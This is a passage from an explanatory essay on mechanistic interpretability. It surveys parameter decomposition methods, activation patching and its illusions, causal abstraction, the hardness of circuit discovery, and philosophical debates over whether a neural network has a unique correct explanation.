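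Features can still reflect something real in the network, since Lindsey's team changed its output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by swapping them. But splitting and absorption are serious problems because both can lower the penalty that the method minimises without making the dictionary describe the network any better.

### Splitting up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, looked for the parts of a network in its weights instead. Training stores what a network learns in its weights, so they thought it natural to look there for its *mechanisms*, the separate pieces of machinery that make up its algorithm. Put all the weights into one long list, θ*. Parameter decomposition writes that list as a sum of components, each as long as the original:

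θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

There are infinitely many ways to do this, so Braun's team added requirements:

- The components should be *faithful*: they must add up to the original weights.
- They should be *minimal*, so that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- Each should be *simple*, with as little computational machinery as possible.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. A single component could contain the relevant part of each of those weights. Deleting it should change the network's answers about the sky but not its answers about tax law. A component can include weights from any layer or attention head, so layers and heads no longer need special treatment.

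The last two requirements come from the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best account of data is the shortest one. A list of what every neuron does would describe a network perfectly, but it would be very long. Braun and colleagues wanted the shortest description of the machinery the network uses on each input, so they required minimality to shorten the list of components and simplicity to shorten the description of each one.

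They measured simplicity by *rank*. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction. A matrix of rank two combines two such operations. The description length for one input is then roughly the total rank of the components used for that input.

### The pentagon again

Braun's team tested the method on the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, in which five features share two dimensions. With directions of length 1, the weight matrix W looks like this:

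| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden number | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second hidden number | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

If only feature 2 is present, at full strength, the hidden numbers are 0.31 and 0.95. The network has used only the second column, and the other eight weights could have been anything. So the obvious candidate for a mechanism is one column, with zeros everywhere else. The costs for this input confirm it:

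| How to divide W | Components needed | Rank of each | Total rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole matrix as one component | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One component per column | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One component per weight | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The description gets longer if the matrix is divided into too few parts or too many. This is the main attraction of description length as a guide, because a plain demand for sparsity doesn't indicate when to stop dividing. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find all five mechanisms here, because they yield at most as many parts as the rank of the matrix, which is two.

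In practice nobody knows the columns in advance, and the method has to find them by training. It repeats these steps on batch after batch of inputs:

1. Run the original network and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Keep only the components with the largest contributions, add them up, and run the network with that sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring this output closer to the original one, to bring the sum of all the components closer to θ*, and to lower the rank of those in use.

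The method recovered the directions of W's columns almost exactly. Braun and colleagues compared each column with its best-matching component and found an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. However, the components were only 0.89 times as long as the columns, so shrinkage reappeared even though the method was meant to solve such problems. Training was also very brittle with five features, and the team had to change how it estimated contributions. A version with 40 features in ten dimensions was easier, with a similarity of 0.996 and a length ratio of 0.94.

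A harder test used a network that had to calculate x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the calculations had to share neurons. The method still found a component for each calculation. When Braun's team deleted half the components at random, the output hardly changed if the component for the current input was kept, but went badly wrong if it was deleted. However, some components also did part of a second calculation. This happened more often when the team split the neurons between two layers, although components still spanned both layers.

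### Removing the other components in any combination

Braun's method chose a fixed number of components for each batch of inputs. Sometimes that was more than the inputs needed, so the method spread one calculation over several components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) has the same aims, but it uses only rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and trains a function to predict which of them matter for each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

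This function gives every subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The method then checks the prediction by weakening the unimportant pieces at random. With *u* for the direction that a subcomponent writes and *v* for the one it reads, the altered weight matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each multiplier *m* is a random number between that subcomponent's *g* and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays at full strength, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere from fully on to fully off. The output should stay the same regardless. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, the game of pulling blocks out of a tower without knocking it over.

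The pentagon passes the test if the pieces are the columns of its weight matrix. When only feature 2 is present, the other four columns have inputs of zero, so the hidden numbers stay at 0.31 and 0.95 whatever those columns' multipliers are. In the output, the interference on the two neighbouring features is at most 0.31, its value in the original network.

The random multipliers matter because components can still be split even when they must add up to the original weights, a requirement that Sharkey's post suggests is probably enough to prevent splitting. A decomposition can use two full copies of column 2, one for weak inputs and one for strong inputs, plus a third component equal to minus the column. The total is still correct, and the output is right whenever only the appropriate copy is on. But if the other copy comes on too, the hidden numbers double. Bushnaq's team describes the extreme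 version, in which every training example has its own made-up component and one leftover component corrects the total. Someone could build this lookup table without looking inside the network.

Random multipliers may miss the most damaging combinations, so Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the multipliers that change the output most. It then trains the subcomponents so that even these multipliers change the output little.

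### Results in language models

Bushnaq's team applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, which were all of them except those that convert between words and activations. VPD had room for 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000, and on average about 205 of them mattered for each token.

To see how much of the model this captured, they measured the loss with different parts switched on. They also worked out how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same loss:

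| What is switched on | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover weights | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 6.7% to 5.3%. By this measure, the explained part of the model performs no better than the original did after an eighth (12.5%) of its training. This is still a good result for the field. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier corresponding figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder in just one layer, though they warn that such comparisons across models are rough.

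The evidence on splitting is stronger. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents in a series of runs, even as the team increased the number available eightfold, whereas the transcoders had kept using all the features available to them.

VPD also did well on attention, which had been hard to decompose. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one to determine how much information to take from it. Interpretability researchers had often described a "previous token head", a single head that attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produce much of that behaviour, and they are spread over several heads. When Bushnaq's team deleted query subcomponents one at a time, only deleting that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

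In another case, the model was given "< u , v" and assigned a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. The team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still predict it. With everything else switched off, 14 were enough, but that set failed completely when an adversary could switch others back on, so it gave a very incomplete account of what the model does. For a closing bracket two tokens earlier, right after "u", a set that had to withstand an adversary contained 162 subcomponents.

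Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that becomes active at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes so that the model would finish the emoticon with an "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, though the team says it picked an easy case, and a conventional small adjustment trained on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects.

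The decomposition is also still vulnerable to an adversary that searches for damaging multipliers. After 20 steps of search, the model's predictions differed moderately from the original (a divergence of 0.83). After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, so supposedly unimportant pieces could wreck the output. Complete resistance might be the wrong goal, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from many pieces that never matter together in practice. But Bushnaq's team doesn't know how much resistance is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

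A forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, give some reason to doubt that. They ran VPD on one weight matrix from each of three existing models and asked a language model judge to pick the odd one out among examples on which a component was active. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD, the judge was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. With the team's own method, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time. Cao's team had an interest in the comparison, and VPD's inventors might have got better results from it, but VPD stayed near chance on the larger models even in settings more favourable to it.

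Cao's method learns a sparse code for the activations and uses each feature in that code as the switch for one weight component. It trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD evaluates them by the output of the whole model. The team used this method to decompose all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 components. GPT-2 small seems to be the largest network anyone had decomposed as a whole by September 2026. For Gemma and Qwen, the team decomposed only a single matrix.

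Cao and colleagues tested the GPT-2 decomposition on a circuit that other researchers had already mapped. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They found components for the known steps, including one that responds to repeated names. Deleting one pair of query and key components from the weights largely removed the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name. Some components were too coarse. One responded to any token after a name, although the circuit depends on the token after "John" specifically.

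### Objections

Sharkey thinks parameter decomposition can finally define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Mechanisms would then be the fundamental units, and the geometry of features would follow from them. For example, the network would represent the days of the week on a circle because some later mechanism requires that arrangement.

Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, wasn't convinced that decomposing parameters was so different from decomposing activations. He copied Sharkey's paragraphs about the new definition, changed "Parameter Decomposition" to "Activation Decomposition", and argued that the edited paragraphs worked about as well. Sharkey replied that he had designed the method to fix the anomalies of the current wave, so of course it looked similar, but he expected it to make ideas like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

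The one real difference is that the directions in a dictionary can be anything that reconstructs the activations, while weight components have to add up to a particular network's weights and still work when switched on and off. But Cao's team left out both requirements because the extra training terms had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. So Shai's objection is weaker against VPD than against Cao's version, which has been scaled up the furthest.

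Sharkey had claimed that no mechanism can be missing if the components add up to the original weights. Another commenter asked what happens if researchers explain many small components but are left with a big one they can't explain. VPD does have a leftover component, but dropping it raises the loss by only 0.01, which is fairly reassuring. The unexplained part seems to be partly in the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, which account for most of the remaining loss, and partly in subcomponents that matter but that no one understands. For example, Bushnaq's team could not work out what one of the five attention outputs in a layer of the bracket example responds to.

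Another commenter pointed out that two unrelated mechanisms might both need the full value of the same weight. If the weight is 1, two components that share it could have 0.5 each, and then neither would work alone. Making the shared weight its own component would solve this but lengthen the description. If such overlaps are everywhere, the shortest accurate description might be little better than the original network. This is an empirical question, but the small number of subcomponents that VPD needs per token suggests that overlaps aren't everywhere, at least in a small model.

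The method also has trouble with mechanisms that are always in use, because it separates two mechanisms by finding inputs that need one and not the other. In the forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant conceded that it would have difficulty separating several circuits in a layer if the model used all of them on every token. The previous-token pair comes close to this, with subcomponents that matter on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens.

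The problem of multidimensional features is also less settled than Sharkey's argument suggests. In theory, a mechanism of rank two would handle the circle of days. But VPD only finds pieces of rank one, and a separate step has to group them into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used that step and did not tune it carefully. VPD therefore replaces the difficulty of deciding where a feature ends with that of deciding which pieces belong together.

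The most serious objection comes from Bushnaq's own team. Researchers want a short description of the network's computation, including how its parts interact at nonlinear steps such as ReLUs. VPD minimises the length of a description of the weights in use, which is only a proxy for that. Two subcomponents can both be simple and still interact in a complicated way, and nobody has a general measure of how simple a mechanism is. This matters because the whole case for weight components over features rests on having a better quantity to minimise. VPD's quantity is probably better, since it stops feature splitting, but it could have failures that don't show up in a 67-million-parameter model.

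### Training networks to be sparse from the start

Another way to get cleaner parts is to train a network that has them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary "dense" network, every neuron in a layer can take input from everything the layer receives. With most weights at zero, each neuron has few connections, so a researcher has a much better chance of tracing them.

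They compared these sparse models with dense ones of similar loss. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Deleting only those circuits badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary. The activations also became sparser as the weights did.

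*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

A sparse network lacks most of the connections that a dense network could use, so it generally has to be larger to do equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports only that such models keep "some language modeling capability". A developer competing on performance has little reason to accept that loss of capability, and an explanation of a sparse model doesn't automatically explain the dense model that people use.

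Gao's team has a possible answer to the second problem. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called "bridges" to translate each model's activations into the other's. Training also requires combinations of layers from the two models to predict text well. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to map it onto the dense one. But the bridges only ensure that the models can exchange activations and still predict well. The dense model might compute the same thing differently, so the circuit would still need testing there.

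## How to tell whether a microscopic explanation is true

Researchers who study circuits mostly agree on the basic test of an explanation. If someone claims that a part of a network does a certain job, then changing that part should change the output in a predictable way. Anyone with a copy of the network can run this test.

The crudest change is to delete the part by setting its activations to zero. But its activations may never be zero in normal use, so deleting it can disrupt the rest of the network in ways that have little to do with the part's function. Many researchers therefore prefer *activation patching*, which replaces the part's activations with those from a different input.

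### A patching experiment

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out which components recall the location, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activations of one component, such as an attention head.
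2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activations into that component.
3. Look at the answer. If it changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component is important for recalling where a landmark is.

A patch usually doesn't change the model's answer, because several components do the same job, so researchers measure how much the probabilities change. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the shop and John gives someone a drink, GPT-2 small typically assigns the correct answer, "Mary", about 33 times the probability of "John". A patch that cuts this ratio to 6 has a substantial effect, even though "Mary" is still the answer.

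It also helps to use pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who mapped the circuit for this task, found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name. Later heads use the signal to attend to the other name. If the second prompt changes only "Mary and John" to "John and Mary", any effect of the patch must come from the order of the names.

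### Causal abstraction

A successful patch shows that a component matters, but not that it does what the researcher thinks. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test, based on *causal abstraction*. The researcher writes the explanation as a short algorithm and specifies which part of the network holds each intermediate result. The researcher then replaces an intermediate result with its value from a different input, in both the algorithm and the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output for every choice of inputs and intermediate results.

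Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. Both algorithms give the same outputs, so comparing inputs with outputs can't distinguish them. A researcher can instead run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity in the part suspected of holding the intermediate sum with that part's activity from a run on 4, 5 and 7. If the part holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now contains 9, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds the sum of the last two, it now contains 12, and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13.

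In a real network, the researcher often doesn't know where an intermediate result is stored, so Geiger's group also proposed using gradient descent to find a direction in activation space that gives the right outputs when patched. But a search rewarded for the right outputs may find a direction that produces them through the wrong mechanism.

### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen in a network with three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the hidden activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third, so the network returns its input. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first neuron also contains the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

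A patch can give a perfect result by the usual standard even when the network doesn't normally use the patched direction to compute its output. Suppose we run this network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher might conclude from this that the network stores its number along that direction. But replacing the first two activations completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The partial patch changed the output because it moved part of the first neuron's difference into the second neuron, which is never active in normal use.

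The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov's team searched for a direction that encodes the order of the names, first among the neurons of layer 8, where Wang's group had found no significant contribution to the task. They then searched the *residual stream* just after that layer, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. At 0% the patch had no effect, and at 100% it made the two names equally likely.

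| What the team patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that relevant later computations can use | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

A reduction of 46.7% takes typical odds of 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1, a large effect for one direction in one layer. But most of the effect disappears after removing the part of the direction that cannot influence anything by itself. Patching the whole layer even raised the model's confidence in the right name slightly. The direction in the residual stream passes all three checks.

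Such false directions are probably common. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that layer's activations have no effect on its output, so a search has many inert directions to use. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which can't contain anything learned in training.

They found a similar illusion for facts. A patch could make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the inert part. They also showed that a popular method for editing facts in the weights is roughly equivalent to a patch of this kind, which would explain why the edits worked even in layers that didn't seem to store the fact. Changing what a model recalls is therefore poor evidence of where it stores the information.

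The Dallas experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is less exposed to this problem, because Lindsey's team didn't choose the Texas and California features by searching for whatever would produce "Sacramento". The swap could still have put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, but then getting the right capital would be quite a coincidence.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

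Makelov and colleagues point out that, in their three-neuron example, rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one without changing what the network computes. The third neuron counts as the real carrier of the number only if one prefers to explain the network in terms of individual neurons. They argue that real networks are different, because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. But the example raises the question of whether the tests always select a single explanation.

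They don't, as a slightly bigger network shows. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden neurons:

| a, b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network takes the first neuron's value, subtracts twice the second's, adds the other two, and outputs "yes" if the total is more than a half. The first two neurons compute "at least one, but not both". The last two compute "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". If either pair is deleted, the other still gives the right answer on every input. Two researchers looking for a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour could therefore report different circuits and different algorithms, and both would pass the test.

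More testing would resolve that disagreement, since deleting both pairs breaks the network and deleting only one doesn't. The network contains two mechanisms, and each researcher had found one. But ambiguity can remain even within a single pair. In a network with only the first two neurons, the first neuron could mean "at least one input is on" or "the number of inputs that are on". If a researcher swaps activations between any two inputs, both interpretations predict the same final answer.

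Researchers have counted the possible explanations of one small trained network and found more than one at every step. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal abstraction test perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several subspaces of the activations equally well. It isn't clear how far this extends to language models. They are larger, which leaves room for many more explanations, but their tasks are also richer, which gives researchers many more ways to tell those explanations apart.

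### A microprocessor with a known design

Another way to evaluate a method is to try it on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation gives the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors. Engineering students learn that such a chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead anyone to that description.

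They treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", then removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removal made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped some games but not others for the remaining 385. Those 385 help with simple operations such as adding binary digits, which one game happened to need and another didn't, but a researcher could easily conclude that some of them are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

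The other methods did little better:

- Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the examples that Jonas and Kording show has any direct connection with brightness.
- A statistical analysis of which regions influence which got some connections right. It also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed an obvious connection from the accumulator to the registers in *Pitfall*.
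- Compressing all the activity into six signals revealed the chip's clock and whether it was reading or writing memory. This is correct, but says little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording had complete data and could run any experiment they liked, so their failure is sobering. But they acknowledge that games were a poor choice of behaviour, because each one uses many functions at once. If the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation, removing transistors would have been much more informative. They also think the right structure would have been fairly easy to test if someone had proposed it.

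Interpretability researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by choosing prompts that differ in a single respect and by reading the weights to see how a part produces its result. The study is therefore a strong argument against inferring a part's function from the damage caused by removing it, but a weaker one against tracing circuits. It also sets a reasonable standard for new methods, which should recover a known design before anyone relies on them.

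### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even a perfect test is useful only if researchers can find an explanation to test. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation it takes to find one. One of their problems is to find a circuit with no more than a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. A network of 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, which is too many to check one by one.

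Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so there is very probably no fast method that works for every network. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help in general. For many of the hard problems, they also ruled out fast methods that would get close to the smallest circuit or find it with high probability.

Matching the network on every possible input is harder still. To check a proposed circuit on one input, a researcher only has to run it once. But a network with 300 input units that are each on or off has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi's team thinks this difference helps explain why circuits that look faithful in experiments are often not faithful in general.

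Some less ambitious searches are easy. Adolfi and colleagues define a *quasi-minimal* circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, though it may also contain neurons that do nothing. If a researcher deletes a network's neurons one by one until none are left, some deletion must break the behaviour, and the circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal. With 1,000 neurons, the researcher can find such a deletion in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range of deletions in which the behaviour breaks.

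The hardness results concern the worst case, which training may never produce. Adolfi and colleagues respond that researchers don't yet know enough about trained networks to assume that real cases are easier. They add that existing methods for finding circuits often disagree with each other and return unfaithful circuits, as one would expect if real cases were hard too. These failures suggest that real cases are hard, but they could also come from bad methods applied to easy problems.

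The results also matter less for a theory than they may seem to, because a researcher can understand a mechanism without knowing whether it is the smallest one possible. Olah's team, for example, found curve detectors in InceptionV1 without solving any general search problem. Adolfi's team also shows that some of the hard problems can be converted into well-studied problems that have better-understood methods. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A guarantee that a circuit matches the network over a stated range of inputs would be useful even if the circuit were larger than necessary.

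### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Some philosophers think the field worries too much about competing explanations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one mechanism, and then explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither is the one true description, and which is more useful depends on the question. Williams and colleagues think the same may be true of feature splitting, where a coarse dictionary and a fine one could both be good for different purposes.

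This answer works when two explanations describe different levels, because they can both be true, but it doesn't help when they conflict at the same level. If one researcher thinks that a network depends entirely on the first pair of neurons in the example above, and another thinks that it depends entirely on the second pair, they make opposite predictions about what a deletion will do, so at least one of them must be wrong. A more radical response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. That would be enough for many engineers, but it makes the choice of parts a matter of convenience, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that features or mechanisms are a network's fundamental units.

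Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take almost the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They think that a network that has learned general rules already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A table of the network's outputs could be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because it has no intermediate steps.

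They also connect understanding with compression. An equation and a starting position can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions over time. An explanation of a network should likewise be much shorter than the behaviour it accounts for. Compression can't be the only criterion, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), therefore assesses interpretability methods by a broader set of explanatory virtues.

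Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal explanation of a network is unique. Even if they are right, researchers need a way to recognise it. To match an explanation's steps to activations, they must decide which directions to compare, a choice that the three-neuron example leaves open. Virtues such as brevity can help rank the candidates, as description length does in parameter decomposition, but the shortest account of a network needn't be the one that best describes how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that their programme rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn.

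### Rules for drawing conclusions

Researchers could also agree on what each kind of evidence shows, without first agreeing on what the ideal explanation is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose a set of principles for this, drawn largely from mistakes in neuroscience. They ask researchers to separate several claims that are easy to confuse:

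- The network contains some information, which a probe can establish.
- The network uses that information.
- A part that affects the behaviour has a specific job.
- Several parts with known jobs depend on each other in a specific way.

Moving from one claim to the next takes new evidence. For example, when scientists temporarily silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds immediately stopped singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had also disrupted regions downstream, so singing seemed to depend on the silenced region more than it does. Deleting an attention head from a language model can cause the opposite error, because later parts of the model sometimes partly compensate, which makes the head seem less important than it is.

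An experiment on mice shows how silencing parts both separately and together can reveal redundancy. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. Silencing one half briefly disturbed the activity there, but it soon recovered. When the experimenters silenced both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the waiting period. These results indicate that each half can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. No single deletion could have established this, and the same approach would have revealed the two redundant pairs of neurons in the earlier example.

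Hu's team also wants researchers to treat their choice of which part of a network to study as a hypothesis, and to check what stays the same when conditions change. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant through training while the components that carried it out changed. In other work, separately trained sparse autoencoders found different features but similar subspaces. The stable description may therefore be at a higher level than the one the researcher started with.

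Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers should study the task, the algorithm and the physical parts together, because findings about one narrow down the hypotheses about the others. For example, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood what each circuit did much better after someone had worked out the steps that recognising speech requires.

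Following these rules would reduce false claims, but the rules don't specify how much evidence is enough. Hu and colleagues note that patching results can change with the choice of replacement input and the measure of success, and their principles don't provide a way to decide which choices are right. Kuhn's physicist could use optical theory to show that an instrument measures wavelength. Interpretability researchers agree that an explanation should hold under intervention, but they have no comparable theory for determining which interventions it must hold under.

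### Whether small circuits can be settled

Olah's case for starting with small parts depends on the claim that researchers can establish beyond reasonable doubt what a small circuit does. Vilas and colleagues object that even this work involves assumptions, since researchers have to choose the parts, inputs and behaviour to study. The superposition of features shows how much these choices matter, because researchers who assumed that neurons were the natural parts had to change their minds.

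The claim still holds in a limited form. Given particular neurons, weights and a range of inputs, what the circuit computes is a mathematical question, and it has a definite answer if the circuit is small enough. For example, a NAND gate on the microprocessor consists of a few transistors, and it outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Anyone can verify this by trying the four possible inputs, and none of Jonas and Kording's difficulties casts doubt on it. The curve detectors come close to this standard, because Olah's team could read the algorithm from the weights and then build a working replacement by hand.

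Nobody can tell from the gate alone that it belongs to an adder, or why *Donkey Kong* needs to add anything, because both depend on the rest of the machine. Similarly, a researcher may know exactly what a circuit in a neural network computes and still be wrong about whether the network relies on it, whether another circuit does the same job, or how later layers use its output.

The evidence for circuits in language models is also weaker than the evidence for curve detectors. An attribution graph describes a trained substitute for the model, so its arithmetic can be exactly right about the substitute and still be wrong about the model. Small circuits in language models are closer to well-supported hypotheses than to the axioms of mathematics, to which Olah compared small circuits. Intervening on the original model remains the best way to find out which of these hypotheses are wrong.

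## From circuits to the behaviour of whole networks

Researchers could work out what thousands of small circuits do and still not understand the network that contains them. Some critics expect this, and their argument is much older than interpretability research.

### The objection from complexity

The classic version comes from Philip Anderson, a physicist who studied how large numbers of atoms behave together. In *More Is Different* (1972), he accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that knowing them is enough to reconstruct the world.

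One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. About 30 billion times a second, the nitrogen slips through to the other side and turns the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule with twice the weight, inverts a tenth as often. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never inverts, so a chemist can treat its left- or right-handedness as permanent. The same laws govern all three molecules, but handedness is only a useful concept for the biggest. Superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries current without resistance, is a more dramatic case, because physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did.

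Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, apply similar reasoning to neural networks. They regard a large network as a complex system, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no small group of them has. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a person neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also start at a higher level, with patterns of activity across many neurons.

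Their article in AI Frontiers also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to use probably can't capture what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can only work with something like a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary of the main patterns would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part.

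The argument about length is strong against explaining a whole model in a form one person can grasp, but weaker against a theory. Nobody can summarise an oak tree's DNA in a paragraph, but the table that relates DNA to proteins fits on one page and works for every oak. A theory of neural networks could similarly be a short account of the kinds of parts and how they combine, alongside a catalogue too long for anyone to read. Someone worried about a rare case would still have to look it up in the catalogue, which could take a lot of work.

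The comparison with weather is also incomplete, because forecasters don't follow individual molecules but still need to know how strongly water vapour absorbs heat radiation, which depends on the structure of the water molecule. Different levels of explanation can constrain each other even when nobody can derive one from the other. Anderson thought it was all but impossible to work up from the parts to the whole, but that explaining a known phenomenon through its parts could be very fruitful, as it was when biochemists explained genetics. Olah's example of a gas is similar, because the behaviour of the molecules explains where the gas law fails.

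So Anderson's argument is mainly a warning that researchers usually have to notice a large-scale phenomenon before they can explain it in terms of its parts. This doesn't rule out a microscopic theory of neural networks, but it makes it reasonable to ask for cases in which the parts have explained a large-scale phenomenon.

### Induction heads

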